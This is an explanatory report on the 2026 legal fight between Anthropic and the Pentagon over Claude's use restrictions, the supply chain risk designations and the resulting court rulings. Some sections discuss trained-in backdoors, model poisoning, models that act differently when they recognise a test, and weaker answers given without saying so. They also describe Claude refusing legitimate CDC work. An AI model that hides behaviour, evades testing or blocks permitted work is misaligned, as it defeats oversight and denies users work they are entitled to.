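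Lawyers only had to delete two clauses to end the two restrictions. If Claude had then refused work that the new contract allowed, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers to change that. Reuters' sources were therefore right about the model's training, but readers could easily have concluded that the two restrictions were built into the software.

The Pentagon or Palantir might have tried to retrain Claude. Researchers have shown that someone with access to a model's weights can weaken its refusals with a fairly small amount of extra training. But the district court described Anthropic's role as supplying a model for others to run, and it is not clear that this gave anyone else the ability or the right to alter it. Extra training can also make a model worse at other tasks, so the department would have had to test Claude again. In many cases it would have been easier to rephrase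 the request or tell Claude who was asking and why.

Anthropic could not access or change the model the Pentagon already had, though it was hard for the Pentagon to get a better or more compliant Claude without the company's help. Much of the technical argument in court was about which of these facts mattered more.

### The prompts that Claude refused at the CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had trouble with Claude's safeguards in 2025 because the commercial model it was using refused some of its prompts. The district court did not describe the prompts or specify whether training or monitoring had caused the refusals. One plausible explanation is that CDC scientists study dangerous pathogens, and some of their questions resemble those someone building a biological weapon might ask.

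A contract allowing every lawful use would not have fixed this, because the obstacle was in the product. Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, which took some time. In correspondence between Amodei and Michael, Anthropic's side described the problem as "almost resolved".

Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Judge Lin found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. The D.C. Circuit gave such refusals more weight. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", presumably including this one, and he counted that in the Pentagon's favor.

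The incident is weak evidence against Claude Gov, which Anthropic built partly to avoid such refusals. But it supports the more general point that a model's training can unintentionally block legitimate government work, and that the agency may then have to wait for the company to help. The CDC could wait, but a military unit under fire might not be able to.

### The memorandum of 2 March

Emil Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026 contained the government's entire rationale for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to the district court.

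Michael argued that Anthropic had a motive to interfere with the military's use of Claude and the technical means to do it. As evidence of motive, he cited the company's contract terms, the approval role it had supposedly demanded, its statements to the press and its question about a military operation. He wrote that together these had made Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat".

Michael also wrote that the contract terms amounted to an "operational veto". Anthropic could not see or stop a forbidden use, so if the terms were a veto, they were an unusual one. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never tried to use the policy to exert command over a customer.

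A contract can limit people even if the software does not enforce it. A careful commander might have avoided a use that lawyers were still arguing about. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the terms covered an overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. If Anthropic could not switch Claude off, the dispute could not have made the software fail, but it could still have made people hesitate to use it.

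Two courts later reached opposite conclusions about whether the memorandum justified the government's actions. There was much less dispute about how Claude Gov runs, because the government did not contest most of what Anthropic told the San Francisco court.

### Could Anthropic interfere with a model the military was using?

Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt the military had crossed one of its red lines, but he did not explain how.

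Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from Kaplan and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to these, once the company hands over a model for use on the department's systems, it cannot access that copy to change it, shut it down or read what users type into it. Anthropic also told the appeals court that it cannot operate the classifiers and probes that monitor a running model. Classifiers are programs that sort text into categories such as safe and harmful, while probes detect signals inside the model.

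The government gave up this claim within weeks. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the district court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed model's weights do not change as people use it, so the department would have the same model throughout an operation. The model can become less useful if the world changes, for example if an enemy adopts a kind of vehicle that was not in its training data. But that kind of drift happens because nobody has updated the model, and the remedy is a newer version.

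The word "backdoor" can mean two things. One is a hidden route by which a company gets into a system that a customer is running, and according to undisputed evidence, Anthropic had none. The other is a hidden behavior that somebody trains into the model before delivery, such as giving worse answers whenever a certain word appears. Anthropic's lack of access after delivery does not rule out the second kind, since the behavior would already be in the model.

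The department's main protection against hidden behavior is the testing that it and the cloud companies do before approving each new version. It was also auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, looking for malicious or accidental intrusions. In the San Francisco case, the government never claimed that the audit had found wrongdoing, and it offered no evidence that its own tests were too weak to catch a problem.

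Michael's broadest technical claim was that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". That is true, and the danger comes from outsiders as well as the developer. An enemy might, for example, hide instructions in a document that an analyst gives to the model. But language models in general have this problem, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

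Anthropic executives supplied most of these technical facts, and the company had an interest in the outcome. The facts are still fairly reliable, because the department ran the systems and could have contradicted the company if it was wrong. Government lawyers themselves relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in one of their arguments.

The evidence covers only models on the department's systems under the arrangements that existed at the time, not every version of Claude that a government employee might use. The commercial model that the CDC was using can come with monitoring that intervenes, so customers of that product depend on Anthropic's day-to-day choices.

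### The black box problem

The Pentagon had a better argument than the one Michael began with. It does not depend on Anthropic having secret access or wanting to harm anyone.

Engineers can inspect parts of a model and test its answers, but nobody can check it line by line like an ordinary program or work out everything it will do from its weights. Anthropic has also tried to give its model values. Amodei has written that the company's training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A military user could reasonably ask what such a model would do in a situation that neither the company nor the testers had foreseen.

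If the model openly refused, the user would know and could turn to another tool. It would be more dangerous if the model gave a weaker answer without making that clear, perhaps by leaving out an option its training had taught it to avoid, because an officer might never notice. This could happen without Anthropic planning it, since training can change a model's behavior in ways its developers did not intend.

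Two of the three appeals court judges raised this concern at a hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said the government would still worry that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". In September, they ruled for the government without requiring proof of bad motives. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

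This worry remains even though Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model. The company tried to reassure the appeals court by saying it can influence how Claude works for the department "only prior to operational deployment", but that is when a developer shapes a model's values and when anyone who wanted to hide something would have to do it. Government lawyers in the San Francisco case came to rely on this point, arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version to reflect its own moral and policy views.

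Testing reduces the risk but cannot remove it. If the department gives a new version 10,000 realistic prompts and finds no bad answers, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A million uses by the military could still produce up to 300 bad answers. The calculation also holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones. If a bad behavior appears only in response to a cue that nobody thought to test, 10,000 good answers are almost no evidence that it is absent.

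Research in 2025 and 2026 showed this problem in practice. Researchers built hidden behaviors into models and found that ordinary tests could miss them. They also found that models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. Examiners tend to do better when they can study a model's internal workings or its training data, which usually requires the developer's help.

The military also has to keep returning to Anthropic for new versions of Claude. It could keep using an old version that it had tested and trusted, but that version would fall behind newer models, possibly including an adversary's. Each replacement would have new weights that only Anthropic could have produced.

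Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a related argument after the San Francisco ruling and also filed a brief for the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that the judge had paid too little attention to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The argument is reasonable when applied to the contract, since two parties may read the same clause differently in an emergency. It fits the technology less well, because Anthropic had no control over a model once the military was using it.

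Anthropic's lawyers replied that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's contract and corrupted the model in secret, instead of arguing in public about two clauses. This answers the charge of sabotage well, but it does less to address the worry that Claude's training might affect its work without anyone intending it.

A larger problem with the Pentagon's argument is that it applies to every company that trains a model it cannot fully inspect. The other leading developers also teach their models to refuse some requests, and the department would depend on them for new versions too. Officials said the difference was trust, and that Anthropic had lost theirs through its conduct. That could be a sensible reason to prefer another supplier, but it is a judgment about people, and another supplier's model would be no easier to inspect.

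Accepting "any lawful use" would not have solved the problem either. Government lawyers told the district court that the department feared a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was the real danger, Anthropic would have posed just as great a risk after signing everything the Pentagon put in front of it on 27 February.

The department would benefit from more time to test any supplier's model, especially if it could also examine how the company had trained the model. But Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models leaves little time to look for behavior that may appear only in rare circumstances.

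## What did the government do when Anthropic refused?

Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, but none of these measures did that.

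### The Maduro raid

On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Reuters repeated the story in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it. Claude's contribution is unclear.

The raid became part of the contract dispute because Anthropic had reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in it. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had worded the question in a way that implied the company "might disapprove", because US forces had shot people during the raid. Anthropic denied this, saying it had never discussed specific operations with the department and had discussed only routine, "strictly technical matters" with industry partners.

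Both sides may be describing the same conversation. An engineer curious about a model's performance and an executive uneasy about the deaths could both begin by asking whether the model was used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use, and Amodei had already assured the department that the company did not object to it.

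But the government's version has some support. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself gave the appeals court press reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir, though the company suggested this was a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

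Anthropic asked its question after the raid, so the question could not have disrupted the operation. The company's two restrictions also had little to do with a raid by soldiers in a foreign country, and its spokesperson said that neither related to current operations. Michael was worried about the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wondered what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened" during a similar fight. He raised this concern with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one company.

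The worry was reasonable whatever the executive meant. With no other AI model on its classified systems, the Pentagon would have been vulnerable to an outage, bankruptcy or change of management at Anthropic, as well as to a disagreement over ethics.

### The threats in mid-February

Soon after the story about the raid, the administration official told Axios that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership, though the Pentagon would need an orderly replacement. The official complained that the limits left a large gray area. The Pentagon did not want to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block one.

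The threat escalated within days, when a senior Pentagon official told Axios that Hegseth was "close" to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand". The designation is supposed to protect the government's systems, but the official's wording made it sound like a punishment.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, was more restrained. He said the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic and that its partners had to be willing to help troops "win in any fight". But an anonymous source told Axios that senior defense officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance to pick a public fight.

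### The meeting of 24 February

Amodei met Hegseth on Tuesday 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended. The district court relied on her description of the meeting because the government did not dispute it.

Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He did not claim that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering, though six days later Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defense, according to Albergotti. A source told the Associated Press that the conversation was cordial (Vaid, 2026, *Pentagon gives ultimatum to Anthropic over AI curbs*).

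At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" (some news reports said 5:01). He said that if it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency.

Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private companies to put national security needs first. He would declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the two restrictions.

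Albergotti thought this was the most likely outcome. The Pentagon would get unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic could save face by saying the government had forced it to comply. But he thought Anthropic might sue, arguing that the situation did not justify using the act or that the act did not apply to software.

### Were the two threats contradictory?

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one labeled Anthropic a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. In August, Judge Lin made a similar point when she ruled against the government.

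According to Heck, Hegseth presented the threats as alternatives. But a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that Hegseth would carry out both, which would have meant forcing the company to supply Claude while barring the government from using it.

The government could answer that a product can be both essential and risky. A hospital that buys all its oxygen from one company is in danger if that company starts to set conditions, because it cannot do without the oxygen. On this view, the Pentagon could force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude until other models were ready, and then remove it. Michael's account of his conversation with Hegseth fits this explanation well. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, said Trump's and Hegseth's actions had serious legal problems but accepted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised real questions about its supplier's reliability.

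This answer works if the danger was that Anthropic might withdraw Claude or refuse to allow an important use, but not if the danger was sabotage. In early March Michael warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to give false answers on purpose. A government that really expected this would have little reason to force an unwilling company to keep supplying Claude, especially if it also wanted new versions.

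### Amodei's refusal

Amodei published his answer on Thursday 26 February, a day before the deadline. He wrote that the threats did not change Anthropic's position and that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

In the statement, Amodei also tried to show that the refusal was limited. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose suppliers who shared its views. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, presumably in reply to the story about the raid. He added that the company's contracts with the department had never included the two disputed uses, and that as far as Anthropic knew, leaving them out had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

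Amodei renewed his offer to help the department replace Claude and promised to keep the models available for as long as necessary on the terms Anthropic had already proposed. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* that the company was still willing to negotiate but objected to new contract language it had received.

Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either law Hegseth invoked, in September 2025.

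### Trump's order to federal agencies

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it had tried to strong-arm the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

Trump's order applied to the whole government, including agencies that had no part in the dispute. A housing regulator, for example, had to stop using Claude to summarize documents. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" but did not list the others. The ban had no end date, since he wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again.

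Trump wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, but he threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Amodei had offered that help the day before.

### Hegseth's post about contractors

A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He wrote that the company's real aim was to gain a veto over the military's operational decisions, and that he was directing the department to designate it a supply chain risk.

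Hegseth then went much further than keeping Claude out of military systems, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months. Hegseth gave no end date for the contractor ban and called his decision final.

Taken literally, the ban covered work that had nothing to do with defense. A company that sold food to an Army base could not have used Claude to answer emails from its supermarket customers. Amazon ran Claude on its cloud for ordinary businesses and also sold cloud services to the military, and it would have had to give up one or the other.

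### The designations of 3 March

For several days there was only the post. Hegseth signed the formal documents on Tuesday 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He used two laws, which had different effects:

- **Section 3252** is a defense procurement law that covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of troops or weapons. The designation barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for these systems, either directly or through another contractor.
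- **Section 4713** comes from the 2018 supply chain security law and covers information technology more broadly. It let the department refuse to contract with Anthropic and forbid its other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor on work for the department. Lawfare noted that this law can potentially be used to exclude a company from all federal contracts, but Hegseth applied it only to his own department.

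Neither designation had an end date. The Section 3252 letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the department, but the company did not see the reasoning behind either designation until after it sued. The department sent its supporting material for the Section 4713 designation on 19 March, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider it.

A senior Pentagon official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical technology.

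The formal designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude "as a direct part of" contracts with the department, so a company with a Pentagon contract could still use Claude for everything else. Amodei was discussing Section 3252 and had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion. Microsoft, a military supplier, said it would keep offering Claude to all its customers except the department and keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, both of which Hegseth's post would have ruled out if taken literally.

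The measures also lasted for different lengths of time:

| Measure | Whom it bound | What it required | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies | Stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies | Suspended 26 March, ruled unlawful 27 August |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military | End all commercial activity with Anthropic | Same |
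| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The department and its contractors | Keep Anthropic out of national security systems | Same |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The department and its contractors | Keep Anthropic out of the department's contracts and subcontracts | Upheld 25 September, still in force in late November |

The first three measures therefore lasted about four weeks or less. After Judge Lin suspended them, the administration removed the labels covered by her order and took steps to let government employees and contractors use Claude again, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). That did not help Anthropic much at the Pentagon, where the fourth measure still applied. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that measure, partly because the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a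 war.

### The order to remove Claude within 180 days

The department's chief information officer, who oversees its computer systems, then sent its leaders a memorandum on how to carry out the designations. The district court dated the memorandum 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, summarizing the appeals court's opinion, gave 6 March. The officer may simply have written it one day and issued it the next.

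He ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks as soon as practical and within 180 days. The deadline fell at the start of September, a few days later than the six months in Trump's and Hegseth's posts. He also ordered officials to remove the products from the lists and online markets the department uses to buy technology, and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the department also canceled its own contracts with Anthropic.

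The department needed the time because it was still using Claude in a war. The United States had attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the two posts, and a source told Axios that Claude was still supporting operations there on the night of 5 March. According to Ma, AI was helping the armed forces to identify potential targets quickly. The Pentagon had declared Claude a risk to its systems while relying on it in combat. It is hard to believe that officials thought Anthropic was about to sabotage it, though they could argue that keeping Claude was less dangerous than removing it in the middle of a war, which might also have led to deaths.

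### How other agencies complied

Civilian agencies acted much faster. Several cut off Claude on the evening of Trump's post or over the following weekend, and most of the others the district court described did so within a week:

- **27 February.** The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked access to Claude. The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it would stop using Anthropic's products.
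- **28 February.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use a Claude model, explaining that its use was now "strictly prohibited".
- **2 March.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and Claude was gone from its systems by the end of the week.
- **3 March.** The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it received further guidance.

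State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. The Department of Homeland Security blocked Claude with firewalls. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders.

Some agencies seem to have acted before they knew what they would lose. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would normally do first.

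Not every agency fully complied with the president's order. Judge Lin ruled in favor of some of the agencies Anthropic had sued, because they had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps. The agencies that did act were following the order, so their speed is not evidence that they had found anything wrong with Claude. None of the messages the court quoted mentioned a security flaw.

### "Very close here"

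Negotiations continued meanwhile. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei. He had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers and thought that "we are very close here". He appears to have attached new contract language, and wrote that he hoped it would work because he was running out of time.

Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum that called Anthropic hostile. Judge Lin found the two documents difficult to reconcile. Michael may have seen the designation as a bargaining tool that the department could withdraw once it had a deal. Or he may have wanted an agreement while Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company. Lin thought the government was pursuing both aims at once, and that it would probably have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

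Amodei also sounded hopeful on the evening of 3 March, when he told a Morgan Stanley technology conference that "we're going to try our very best" to settle the dispute, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Some of Anthropic's investors had reportedly contacted the administration to try to ease tensions.

### The leaked memorandum

On 4 March, The Information published a message that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on 27 February. He wrote it within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and of OpenAI announcing its own deal with the Pentagon that night.

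Amodei dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the department had said "just straight up lies". He also called OpenAI's employees "gullible", according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026).

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater* quotes Amodei as writing that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it supported AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a political fund supporting Trump. Their donation lends some support to Amodei's contrast between the two companies, but it does not show that donations decided who got a contract.

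On 5 March, Amodei apologized for the tone of the message. He wrote that it had been a difficult day for the company and that the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He denied that Anthropic had leaked it. In the same statement, he said Anthropic would supply its models to the department at nominal cost during the transition, with help from its engineers, for as long as the government allowed.

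The leak came at a bad moment for the talks, and the last email in the court record dates from the same day. Hegseth had already signed the designations by then, so the leak did not cause them. Michael cited the leaked message against Anthropic in a court declaration on 17 March, but the district court found no sign that officials knew about it when they made their decision.

No deal followed. On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco and asked the appeals court in Washington to review the Section 4713 designation.

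## Was the government's response lawful?

Two federal courts gave different answers. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that three of the government's four measures against Anthropic were illegal: Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with the company, and the designation under Section 3252. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the fourth, the designation under Section 4713. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and that designation remains in force.

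### Why there were two cases

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under Section 4713, and a supplier has 60 days after receiving notice to petition it. Anthropic could challenge the Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned basis. It also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's post in that suit. Lawfare reported that Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, five days after it received notice.

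The two laws look alike but differ in a few important words:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's working | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's working |
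| Main steps | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; explain this to Congress; obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence (a department rule) | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent security need justifies a delay; make the same two written findings; specify what kinds of exclusion they allow |
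| What the agency may exclude | The supplier's products from national security systems | The supplier from the agency's information technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, then the appeals court for that region | The D.C. Circuit |

Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left the department open to attacks on its networks. The law does not require the department to warn the supplier first. Lin presumed this was because most adversaries would be foreign and have no constitutional right to a hearing. Section 4713, from 2018, covers more people and more kinds of product but normally gives the supplier a chance to answer.

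### The San Francisco case

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the judge can decide the case. It put everyone back where they had been on the morning of 27 February. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could replace it by any lawful means.

The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency pause. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

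Each side then asked Lin for summary judgment, a final ruling that a judge can give without a trial when nobody disputes the facts that matter. Parloff, who covered the July hearing for Lawfare, noted that both sides thought the case could be decided on the written record. Lin issued a 59-page ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California four weeks after the hearing.

### Retaliation for speech

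The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing, not just that it could have, if Anthropic had kept quiet.

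Government lawyers argued that Anthropic had merely been bargaining over a contract. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been arguing in public about how the government should use a powerful technology. The lawyers did not dispute that the measures would deter others from speaking, so most of the argument was about motive.

Lin found direct evidence of motive in what officials wrote. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael wrote in his memorandum of 2 March that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk in the private emails, and Hegseth first did so after the dispute had reached the newspapers. He also announced the punishment on social media before his staff had written the justification. Lin thought this made little sense unless Hegseth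 wanted to make an example of the company.

The government's best reply was that it had tolerated Anthropic's views on AI safety for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin answered that the government had tolerated the two restrictions for just as long. Its lawyers had also said that the department would fear a secretly altered model whatever the contract allowed, which she took as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

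That inference is weak. On 24 February Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way to avoid designation, by threatening to designate the company only if it did not accept his terms by Friday. Lawyers' arguments from months later are poor evidence of what he would have done if Amodei had said yes.

The breadth of the measures is better evidence of retaliation. Officials who only wanted to stop relying on a supplier whose terms they disliked had no need to stop a housing regulator from using Claude. The government's later behavior also doesn't fit its stated fear of sabotage. In April, officials were discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency was already using it. Lin saw no explanation for why the government would want such help from a likely saboteur.

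Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it uses its power over the public. Lin ruled that this more lenient test did not apply because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond managing a contract. She also ruled that Anthropic would have won under that test. At the hearing, a government lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

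### No chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires "due process", which usually means that the government must warn people and hear their side before it takes away something they have a right to. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, damage to a person's reputation triggers this requirement only if the person also loses a legal right. In a 1971 Supreme Court case, for example, officials had posted the names of supposed heavy drinkers, and shops could not sell them alcohol.

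Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm. The government had called it a danger to national security, and it had lost the right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. The appeals court had ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

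In an emergency, the government may act before hearing from the affected party, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Lin saw no such emergency. The department itself decided when to install new versions of Claude, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before accepting another.

A hearing might also have changed the result, because it would have let Anthropic answer Michael's claim about interference during an operation before Hegseth relied on it. Government lawyers dropped that claim once the company could answer it in court.

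Hegseth threatened the designation three days before he announced it, so Anthropic had some warning. But he told the company only what it had to sign, not why officials thought its software was dangerous, so it could not rebut their reasons.

### The definition and the missing steps

Michael wrote that the veto he saw in Anthropic's contract terms "triggers the legal definition" of a supply chain risk. Lin ruled that it did not. Section 3252 covers an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read this to mean hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

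As a fallback, the government argued that Anthropic's hostility made future sabotage more likely. Lin accepted that judges should defer to officials' predictions about security, but she found nothing connecting an open contract dispute to secret tampering. If the department could use Section 3252 against any supplier it found too difficult to trust, the limits Congress wrote into the law would mean very little.

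She also asked why the department had not simply stopped buying Claude. Government lawyers said that this would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had never raised this concern, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has formally suspended or barred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. Even so, the department was supposed to consider such problems before it acted, and Lin found no sign that it had.

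Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not available, but neither he nor his staff recorded which ones they had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the explanation the law requires. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. He said later that reorganizations had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but nobody had changed the rule.

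Government lawyers called these mistakes harmless because Hegseth had already made up his mind. Lin thought better information might have changed his mind or led Congress to object.

The speed of the process led Lin to find that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext, meaning that officials had produced them to justify a decision Hegseth had made for other reasons. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification on Monday, and Hegseth signed the papers on Tuesday. The only earlier document was a contractor's report dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, and it did not support the risks that Michael described.

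### The ban on contractors' other business

This was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no law let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Since he had no power to order this, the government's lawyers asked Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote.

Lin refused. The post was unambiguous, and several law firms had warned clients to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. The department could also have enforced the ban without announcing anything, by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and at a hearing in March a government lawyer had refused to agree to a court order blocking it.

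### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that neither any statute nor the Constitution let Trump order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin rejected this claim because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his authority. She stopped agencies from carrying out the order, but only because it was retaliatory and gave Anthropic no hearing. An order to drop a supplier might well survive a court challenge if the president had a legitimate reason and followed a fair process.

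Four agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, also won after Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against them. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, defeated a claim that they had imposed an unauthorized sanction, because the record did not show that their actions were final. Those five still lost on free speech and due process.

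Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and it may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Under her ruling, however, it may not use Section 3252 to label Anthropic an adversary without meeting that law's conditions, or punish the company for criticizing the government.

### The Washington case before the ruling

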